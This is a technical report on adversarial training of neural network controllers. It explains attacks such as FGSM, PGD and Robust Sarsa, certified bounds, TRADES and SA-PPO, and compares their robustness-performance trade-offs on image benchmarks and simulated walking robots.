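# Adversarial training of neural network controllers: robustness gained, performance lost, and the effect of attack strength

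## How a neural network controller is attacked and trained against attack

A neural network controller maps what a system observes to the action the system takes. The observations can be joint angles, camera images, laser distance scans or line loads on a power grid, and the actions can be motor torques, steering angles or switching commands. Engineers train these controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, a training algorithm fits the network to recorded pairs of observations and expert actions. In reinforcement learning, where the controller is usually called a policy, the network acts and receives a reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return, which is the total reward of one episode.

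A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to notice, can change the output completely. Researchers first studied this weakness in image classifiers. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs an attack on the current network during training and then trains the network on the adversarial examples it finds. Evaluating the trained network requires measuring both clean and attacked performance. Clean performance, also called nominal, natural or standard performance, is the return, accuracy or success rate without an attack. Attacked performance is the same measure under a stated attack.

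### The closed loop and the three points of attack

Unlike a classifier, which handles each image separately, a controller works in a closed loop. At time t it observes the system's state sₜ and outputs an action aₜ, and the physics of the system turns sₜ and aₜ into the next state sₜ₊₁, which determines the next observation. An error at one step therefore changes every input that follows. A steering error of one degree does no harm in a single camera frame, but if it persists for fifty frames, the car may end up at an angle to the lane that never appeared in the training data. Feedback can also absorb an error, because the next observation shows the deviation and the controller can correct it. For both reasons, the accuracy of single decisions is a poor guide to how the whole system behaves. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes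 this point about robots, where stability may matter more than average accuracy.

An attacker can interfere with this loop through the observations, the actions or the physical world. In an observation attack, the controller receives sₜ + δ instead of sₜ, while the true state is unchanged. In an action attack, the controller chooses aₜ, but the motors receive aₜ + δ. A physical disturbance, such as a push, an extra load or a slippery floor, changes the state itself. After a push, uncompromised sensors still report where the robot is, so a good enough controller can respond. A false observation, however, removes information. If two different states can produce the same altered reading, no amount of training lets the controller tell them apart, and it can at best choose an action that is tolerable in both.

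An attacker who could change the input without limit would win trivially, so attacks are usually restricted to a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each coordinate of the input to ε, while the ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For images, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

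### The min-max objective

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximisation inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an input, y is the correct output, L is the loss and S is the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ in S that gives the current network the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. For a controller trained by imitation, x is an observation, y is the expert's action and L measures the distance between y and the controller's action.

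Reinforcement learning has no correct output to compare with, so the return takes the place of the loss and the two roles change sign:

max over θ of min over attackers of E [ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

The sum runs over all T steps of an episode. The attacker now chooses a sequence of perturbations, and an early one may do no visible harm itself but make a later one more effective.

For each batch of data, the algorithm searches for a harmful δ, then holds that δ fixed and changes θ by one ordinary gradient step on the perturbed data. Danskin's theorem justifies alternating in this way when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient at that maximum is then a valid direction of descent for the whole problem. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, because real networks have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment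 instead, and observed that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. The search also lengthens training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training.

### Searching for the worst perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every coordinate by the full radius in the harmful direction:

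x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were linear within the radius, the single FGSM step would maximize it exactly. This step is enough to defeat an undefended network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of a network with standard training as 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, at a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

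Over a larger radius the loss curves, and one long step can land in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

1. Start at a random point within the radius around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a coordinate has left the interval from x − ε to x + ε, put it back on the nearest edge. This is the projection.
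5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. A thorough attacker also restarts from other random points and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss.

The choice between FGSM and PGD matters as much for training as for testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at a large radius, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. At small radii, where the loss is close to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and works well enough. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses and no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find examples with much higher loss than PGD does.

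### Bounds from below and from above

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of PGD missing an adversarial image. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change a seemingly robust network's classification of an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same radius found an image that the network classified as a two.

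An attack finds one perturbation, and the loss it causes is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Equivalently, performance under attack is an upper bound on worst-case performance. If an attack fails, a perturbation it did not try may still succeed. The defender usually cannot compute the worst loss exactly, because deciding whether a network is robust around even a single input is NP-hard and infeasible at ordinary network sizes, as Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*.

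Interval bound propagation approaches the worst loss from above. Instead of one input, it sends a box of inputs through the network, layer by layer:

1. Give each input coordinate the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and bias b, describe the intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. The new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry made positive.
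3. At an activation function that only rises, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero), apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the output, take the worst combination. For a classifier this is the lowest possible score for the true class against the highest possible scores for the others. For a controller it is the action in the final interval that lies farthest from the desired one.

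No perturbation within the radius can push a unit's value outside these intervals, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst loss, and the corresponding performance is a certified lower bound. Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The bound is loose because the method doesn't track how the units' values depend on each other. For example, if two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic with x between −ε and ε gives a range of −2ε to 2ε for the difference.

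Gowal and colleagues found that training on the bound itself shrinks this gap. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, interval bounds capped their network's error at 68.4% for ε = 8/255, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered the cap only to 68.0%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD caused an error of 2.11%, and the solver proved that no attack could cause more than 2.23%. For comparable networks trained with PGD, the solver found no useful bound within its time limit. Training on the bound also raises the error on clean images, and the increase grows with the difficulty of the task. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a thousand classes, the clean error was 84.0% after training on interval bounds and 48.8% after standard training.

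An interval bound on a controller's action covers only one time step. A guarantee for a whole episode also requires tracking the set of possible states through the dynamics, and the looseness of the bounds accumulates from step to step.

### What makes an attack strong

Attack strength, the amount of harm an attack can do, depends on five things: the radius, the search effort, the objective, the attacker's knowledge of the controller, and adaptation to the defence. Mądry and colleagues' measurements on a single network, trained with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, show how much two of these matter at a fixed radius.

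| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with standard training | 86.0% |

Increasing only the search effort, from FGSM to twenty steps of PGD, changes the result by ten points. The attacker's knowledge of the network changes it more. An attacker who takes the same seven steps but has to use gradients from a copy with standard training barely harms the network. Papers call an attack with full access to the network white-box and one without it black-box. A score under a black-box attack is little evidence of how the network would perform against a better-informed attacker.

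The radius has the most obvious effect on accuracy. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD-trained networks reach a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 47.0% at a radius of 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, where random guessing would give 10%. A robustness figure therefore cannot be interpreted without its radius. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy held up at test radii up to the one used in training, but on MNIST it collapsed shortly beyond that. Robustness against one kind of perturbation also carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths in which the worst-case accuracy across attacks fell below random guessing.

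The objective of an attack on a controller has no counterpart in image classification. An attacker can treat each time step as a separate problem and push the action as far as possible from the one the controller would otherwise take. This takes little computation, but it wastes effort on moments when a wrong action does no harm. An attacker who minimises the controller's return over the whole episode can accept small effects now to bring the system into a state from which it cannot recover. Learned adversaries are policies trained directly on this whole-episode objective.

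Adaptation means designing the attack against the particular defence. It is the component most often missing from evaluations, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that few defences built to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded.

Researchers working on classifiers have since settled on AutoAttack as a common test. It combines four attacks and has no parameters for the tester to set. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the reported robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers. A fixed set of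 attacks makes results comparable, but it cannot replace an attacker who has studied the defence.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A weak attack inflates measured robustness because it fails to find harmful perturbations. It is more troublesome when a defence makes a normally strong attack fail by spoiling the gradients the attack depends on, without removing the harmful perturbations. Two 2018 papers showed that this was common.

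In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients. Some included a step without a usable derivative, such as a non-differentiable image filter. The attackers ran the defended network forwards as usual but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attackers averaged over many random draws. Others ran a network repeatedly on its own output, which made gradients vanish or explode over the long chain of computation. The attackers avoided this chain by rewriting the problem in different variables. The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The PGD-based adversarial training of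 Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, withstood the attacks with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

That last kind of failure can also occur in control, because a closed loop feeds its output back as input hundreds of times per episode. An attacker who differentiates through all the steps of an episode may get useless gradients even from a controller that has no defence.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds. To expose this gap, they used an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. It shifts all pixels at once by small random amounts, measures the loss there and at the opposite shift, estimates the slope from the difference, and averages many such estimates. Under this attack, the accuracy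 of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans the image before classification, fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10, and that of a denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network stayed close to its original 47%. Obscurity also harms training, because a network can lower its training loss by becoming hard to attack with the method used in training, without becoming robust.

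Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- One-step attacks do more harm than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do more harm than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its radius does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not increase the attacker's success.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result. Their absence is weaker evidence that the result is sound, because the list does not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to the habit of treating the list as conclusive.

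### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with first proving, on a constructed example, that training for robustness can force clean accuracy down. They add their own example, in which no classifier does best both with and without an attacker. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no clean errors, but it is always wrong under attack because an attacker can push any input across a boundary. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

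Their training method, TRADES, turns the conflict into a setting. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the output on the clean input and the output on the worst nearby input, whatever the correct label is. Policy smoothing applies the same kind of penalty to a controller's actions. As Zhang and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a similar change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and they suggest this is probably because the task is easier. Because the loss depends on the task, a figure from image classification can't predict the loss for a robot.

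Classifiers have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with networks trained in the standard way. The most robust reached 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images, against 99.5% clean accuracy for the best standard network. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first.) Across the 98, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of standard networks with the same or a similar architecture. This average is rough, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture's figure for more than half of the networks, but the robust networks are clearly less accurate on clean images. After nearly a decade of work on the field's best-studied benchmark, the leading network still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when an attacker adds a barely visible perturbation.

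### A controller with one parameter

The following example, constructed for this report, reduces the controller to a single number so that we can calculate the effect of adversarial training exactly.

A system has a state s, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. An expert who knows s takes the action u = −s. The controller receives s + d, where d is a sensor error of size at most ε = 0.6, and takes the action u = −k(s + d). Its only parameter is the gain k, which expresses how far it trusts its sensor. The loss is the squared difference between the two actions:

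L = (s − k(s + d))² = ((1 − k)s − kd)²

Two averages are enough for what follows: the mean of s² is 1/3 and the mean of |s| is 1/2.

With clean training, d is zero and the average loss is (1 − k)²/3. This loss is smallest at k = 1, where the controller copies the expert exactly.

With random noise, d is uniform between −ε and ε and independent of s, so the cross term averages to zero. The mean of d² is ε²/3, so the average loss is (1 − k)²/3 + k²ε²/3. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = 1/(1 + ε²) = 1/1.36 = 0.735.

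In the worst case an attacker who knows s chooses d. For k between 0 and 1 the most harmful choice has size ε and the opposite sign to s, because then the two parts of the error add up. The loss becomes ((1 − k)|s| + kε)², and its average is

(1 − k)²/3 + k(1 − k)ε + k²ε²

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (2/3 − ε)/(2/3 − 2ε + 2ε²) = 0.0667/0.1867 = 0.357. Gains above 1 or below 0 only add to the worst-case loss. Putting the three gains into the three formulas gives every combination of training and test:

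| Training | Gain k | Clean loss | Loss under random noise | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| Random noise | 0.735 | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.335 |
| Worst case | 0.357 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.321 |

Worst-case training lowers the worst-case loss by 11%, from 0.360 to 0.321, but raises the clean loss from 0 to 0.138. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The controller with worst-case training is the most robust of the three against an attacker who chooses d, but looks like the least robust under random noise, which is a weak attack.

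The example also contains a misleading gradient. At k = 1 the loss is d², which is flat at d = 0. FGSM starts from the clean reading, where the gradient is zero, so it changes nothing and returns an attacked loss of 0, although the true worst is 0.360. More gradient steps from the same starting point do not help, but a random start does, because the slope is nonzero everywhere else. The TRADES penalty is also zero and flat where x′ equals x, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before the first step.

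Worst-case training leaves the gain at 1 when the attack radius ε is below 0.5. If the gain drops slightly from 1 to 1 − h, the worst-case error changes from ε to ε − h(ε − |s|), because the controller passes on less of the attacker's error but adds some of its own by responding too weakly to the true state. To first order in h, the average squared error changes from ε² to ε² − 2hε(ε − mean of |s|), which is an improvement only if ε exceeds the mean of |s|, which is 0.5. Below that radius a small drop in gain increases the loss, and because the worst-case loss is a convex function of k, a larger drop does too. Random-noise training, by contrast, lowers the gain at every radius. At ε = 0.4 it gives k = 0.862 and a worst-case loss of 0.173, compared with 0.160 for the controller that had no robustness training.

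The best worst-case gain falls fast once ε exceeds 0.5. It is 0.68 at ε = 0.55, 0.357 at ε = 0.6 and zero from ε = 2/3 onwards, where the controller ignores its sensor and always takes the action 0. Small image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD similarly ended up giving every image the same label.

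## Simulated walking robots with false sensor readings

Researchers often test learned controllers on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Hopper is a single leg that hops, Walker2d is a pair of legs that moves in a vertical plane, and Humanoid is a whole body in three dimensions. At every step the controller receives a list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities (11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d, 376 for Humanoid), and sets the torques at the joints. The return grows with the distance the robot covers before it falls or the episode ends.

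Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, falsified the sensor readings of simulated walking robots and compared ways of training a controller to withstand the false readings. (This is not the Zhang who developed TRADES.) They used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a controller network that computes the mean of a normal distribution from the observation and draws its action from that distribution. A second network, the critic, learns V(s), the expected return from state s. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a controller that always produces the same action for the same observation, and its critic learns Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in state s.

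### Training on attacked readings

The obvious way to train these robots adversarially is to attack the controller while it learns, without changing the learning algorithm. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, moved the controller's input along the gradient of the squared size of its action, which encourages large, destabilising torques. They used the gradient itself instead of its sign, because a step of the same size in every coordinate makes little sense when one is an angle and another a velocity. The controllers needed a gradual increase in attacks to converge, so the share of attacked steps started at zero and rose to 10% in one set of runs and 50% in another. Results still varied so much that the team trained 15 controllers of each type and kept the one with the best learning curve. They published tests with disturbances to the true state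 and changes in physical parameters such as mass, but left out their results on false observations for lack of space.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used the critic to guide the attack. They computed how the critic's value changes with the observation, tried many random distances in the harmful direction, and kept the false observation that led to the action the critic rated worst. They then retrained competent DDPG controllers under this attack. The retrained controllers earned more reward than ordinary ones over a wide range of altered physical parameters, but they were not tested on attacked observations. So neither paper showed that training on false readings protects a walker against them.

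Zhang and colleagues found that PPO controllers performed far worse after training with attacks. A Hopper controller trained normally earned a return of 3,168 without an attack. Training with critic-based attacks on half of the steps reduced this attack-free return to 174, and training with attacks on every step reduced it to 6. A likely reason is that a robot with false readings falls almost at once, so the algorithm never collects the experience it needs to learn to walk.

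The collapse is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. PPO's critic rates only states, not actions, so the attack had to use the false reading ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). That reading describes a bad situation, but an action suited to it may do no harm in the robot's real situation, a mismatch that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also attacked far more than the 10% of steps in which Mandlekar and colleagues had disturbed the state.

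DDPG is a fairer test because its critic rates actions. Training it on attacked readings was more ineffective than unstable. The Hopper controller trained with attacks on half of the steps earned a return of 2,694 without attacks, compared with 3,302 for the plain controller. Under the strongest of five attacks, its return fell to 41, compared with 606 for the plain controller. It also earned less than the plain controller under the critic attack used in its training (1,789 compared with 2,504).

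### A decision process with false observations

To analyse the problem, Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), rewards R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may show when the true state is s. Each step then runs as follows:

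1. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false reading ŝ from B(s).
2. The controller sees only ŝ and draws an action a from π(a|ŝ).
3. The system moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

For the walkers, B(s) contains every reading within ε of s in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout. The controller's value under the strongest such attacker satisfies

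Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

When the controller is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are false readings and whose reward is the negative of the controller's. A strongest attacker therefore always exists. Value iteration can find it in a small system, but finding the best controller is harder.

### Three states in which random action beats the best policy

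Zhang and colleagues use a system with three states and two actions to show the difficulty. Action A₁ keeps the system in its current state, and A₂ moves it to the next one.

| True state | A₁ | A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | stay, reward 0 | move to S₂, reward 1 |
| S₂ | stay, reward 1 | move to S₃, reward 0 |
| S₃ | stay, reward 1 | move to S₁, reward 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may show any of the three states at any time.

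Without an attacker, the best policy takes A₂ in S₁ and A₁ in the other two states, and earns 100 from every start. An attacker who knows this policy shows S₂ whenever the true state is S₁, and S₁ whenever it is S₂ or S₃. The controller then takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. A controller that ignores the reading and chooses its action by coin toss collects a reward on half of the steps, whatever the attacker shows.

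| Policy | Clean return from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ in S₁, otherwise A₁ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin toss | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always A₁ | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always A₂ | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, but here no policy does. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always A₁" does, and at least 50 from S₁, as the coin toss does. To earn 100 from S₂ under attack, it must always take A₁, whatever the attacker shows. But then it never leaves S₁ when it starts there, so it earns nothing from that state.

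No policy is best from every state at once, but a designer who knows how often episodes begin in each state can still rank the policies. If all three starting states are equally likely, "always A₁" averages 66.7 and the coin toss averages 50.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that such conflicts are rare. They prove that if a false reading never changes which action is optimal, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, so robustness need not reduce clean return. The three-state attacker is designed to violate this condition. Li and colleagues hold that in complex tasks the states that violate it make up almost none of the state space, but their proof assumes a finite set of actions. A walker's torques vary continuously, and its best torque usually changes at least slightly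 with its posture.

### From a bound on the loss to a penalty

The coin toss is safe because its action distribution is the same for every reading. Zhang and colleagues used this observation to bound the return a controller can lose under attack. An attacked controller π behaves like a different controller π′, where π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)) and ν(s) is the false reading shown in state s. An earlier theorem by Achiam and colleagues bounds the difference between two controllers' returns when their action distributions are close.

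The measure of closeness is the total variation distance D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1. Let D be its largest value between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states and allowed readings, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. The immediate rewards then differ by at most 2·R_max·D, and the drift into different states later on adds at most 2γ/(1 − γ)²·R_max·D. Together:

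V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

Training that makes D small therefore limits the damage. D itself is awkward to minimise, and three changes make it practical:

1. Replace total variation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, using the inequality D_TV ≤ √(KL/2).
2. Use the normal distribution of the PPO controller. When the covariance Σ does not depend on the state, KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), where μ is the mean action. This is half the squared shift in the mean action, measured relative to the controller's own randomness.
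3. Replace the maximum over all states, which nobody can search, with a sum over the states the robot visits.

The result has the same form as the right-hand term of TRADES, with actions in place of class scores. For DDPG, which has no action distribution, the penalty is the distance between the actions π(s) and π(ŝ).

### The SA-PPO loss and training loop

PPO compares the new controller with the one that collected the data. For each recorded action, ρ is its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one, and the advantage A estimates how much better the action was than the average action in that state. State-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO) minimises the mean over visited states of

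−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A) + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

The left-hand term is ordinary PPO, which makes good actions more likely but removes the incentive to move ρ beyond 0.8 or 1.2 in one update. The right-hand term is the smoothing penalty, and κ sets its weight. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current controller on true readings for 2,048 simulation steps.
2. Fit the critic to the returns and estimate the advantage of each action.
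3. For every visited state, search within the current radius for the reading that changes the action distribution most.
4. Update the controller on the combined loss, in ten passes through the data.
5. Raise the radius slightly. It grows from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training.

The robot acts on true readings in step 1, so it can learn to walk while the penalty smooths its responses. This avoids the probable cause of the collapse under direct attack.

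The search in step 3, like the one in TRADES, starts at a point where the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes ten gradient steps, adding random noise to each, but may miss the true maximum. Convex relaxation instead computes an upper limit on the maximum, using interval bounds combined with a tighter method. The true penalty cannot exceed this limit, so minimising the limit holds the penalty down. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network.

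Later papers still use this method. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, keeps the original radii for Hopper and Walker2d and includes the penalty with a weight of 0.3, although its default search takes only two steps. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) uses SA-PPO as a comparison method. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies robots that plan paths around each other, combines the penalty with training on attacked readings and computes the attacks against a frozen, already trained controller.

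### How much the bound guarantees

At γ = 0.99, the value used in the PPO experiments, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and the constant in front of D is 19,802 times the largest reward. But discounted returns lie between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can lower them by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is tighter than this limit only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. For a single torque, D stays below that threshold only if the attack shifts the mean action by less than about 2.5% of the action's standard deviation.

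The trained controllers have not been proven to stay within that range. Using convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues certified upper limits on the KL divergence of 0.123 for Hopper, 0.098 for Walker2d and 3.53 for Humanoid, which by the inequality above limit total variation to 0.25, 0.22 and 1.33. The first two limits are more than twenty times too large, and the third gives no information because total variation cannot exceed 1. The true differences may be smaller than the certified ones, and the KL limits for plain PPO are far larger (about 32 for the two smaller robots and 925,140 for Humanoid). The theorem gives a good reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that it works has to come from testing the controllers under attack.

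### Two attacks that do not need the training critic

In the critic attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, a critic that is poorly trained, or whose value jumps with tiny changes in the action, gives the attacker a useless direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that do not use this critic.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the reading ŝ that maximises KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)), again with SGLD. It is a step-by-step attack of the kind described earlier and needs only the controller. SA-PPO is trained to keep this same divergence small, so it would be expected to score well under MAD.

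The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack trains a new critic for the finished controller. The attacker runs the controller, records each state, action and reward (s, a, r) along with the next state and action (s′, a′), and minimises the sum of

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The left-hand term is the standard Sarsa rule for learning the value of a fixed policy. The right-hand term keeps the value from jumping when the action changes slightly, so that the gradient gives the attacker a useful direction. The attacker then changes ŝ in small steps to minimize Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state of the action chosen from the false reading.

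The smoothness term makes the attack much stronger on the smaller robots. The attack reduced the plain Hopper controller's score to 2,757 without the term and to 779 with it. The Hopper controller trained with SA-PPO and SGLD scored 3,643 under the attack without the term, which would have looked like complete robustness, and 1,403 under the full attack. On the plain Humanoid controller, however, the attack did more damage without the term, reducing the score to 716 compared with 1,036 with it.

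### Returns under each attack

Zhang and colleagues tested each controller on 50 episodes per attack, at the same radius as in training. The radii apply to normalised readings. The random attack adds uniform noise, and RS+MAD minimises a weighted mix of the RS and MAD objectives. "Attacked 50%" and "attacked 100%" are PPO controllers trained directly on readings altered by the critic attack.

| Robot, radius | Training | Clean | Critic | Random | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
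|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Plain PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| | Attacked 50% | 174 | 69 | 141 | 42 | 49 | 44 |
| | Attacked 100% | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 | 3,666 | 3,080 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 3,704 | 3,698 | 3,709 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Plain PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
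| | Attacked 50% | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −12 | −11 |
| | Attacked 100% | −113 | −112 | −111 | −112 | −114 | −115 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,895 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,475 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | Plain PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| | Attacked 50% | 234 | 198 | 240 | 148 | 98 | 102 |
| | Attacked 100% | 141 | 140 | 142 | 140 | 113 | 113 |
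| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,614 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 6,401 | 6,398 | 6,208 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

Under the strongest attack in each row, plain PPO keeps 17% to 23% of the return it gets without an attack. SA-PPO with SGLD keeps 40% on Hopper, 50% on Walker2d and 92% on Humanoid. Later attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, reduced SA-PPO's returns further.

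How robust a controller appears depends on the attack used to test it. Plain PPO on Walker2d loses at most 3% of its return under the critic, random and MAD attacks, and so appears to need no defence, but it loses 80% under RS. SA-PPO also looks much safer under MAD than under RS on the two smaller robots, as one would expect because MAD shares the defence's objective.

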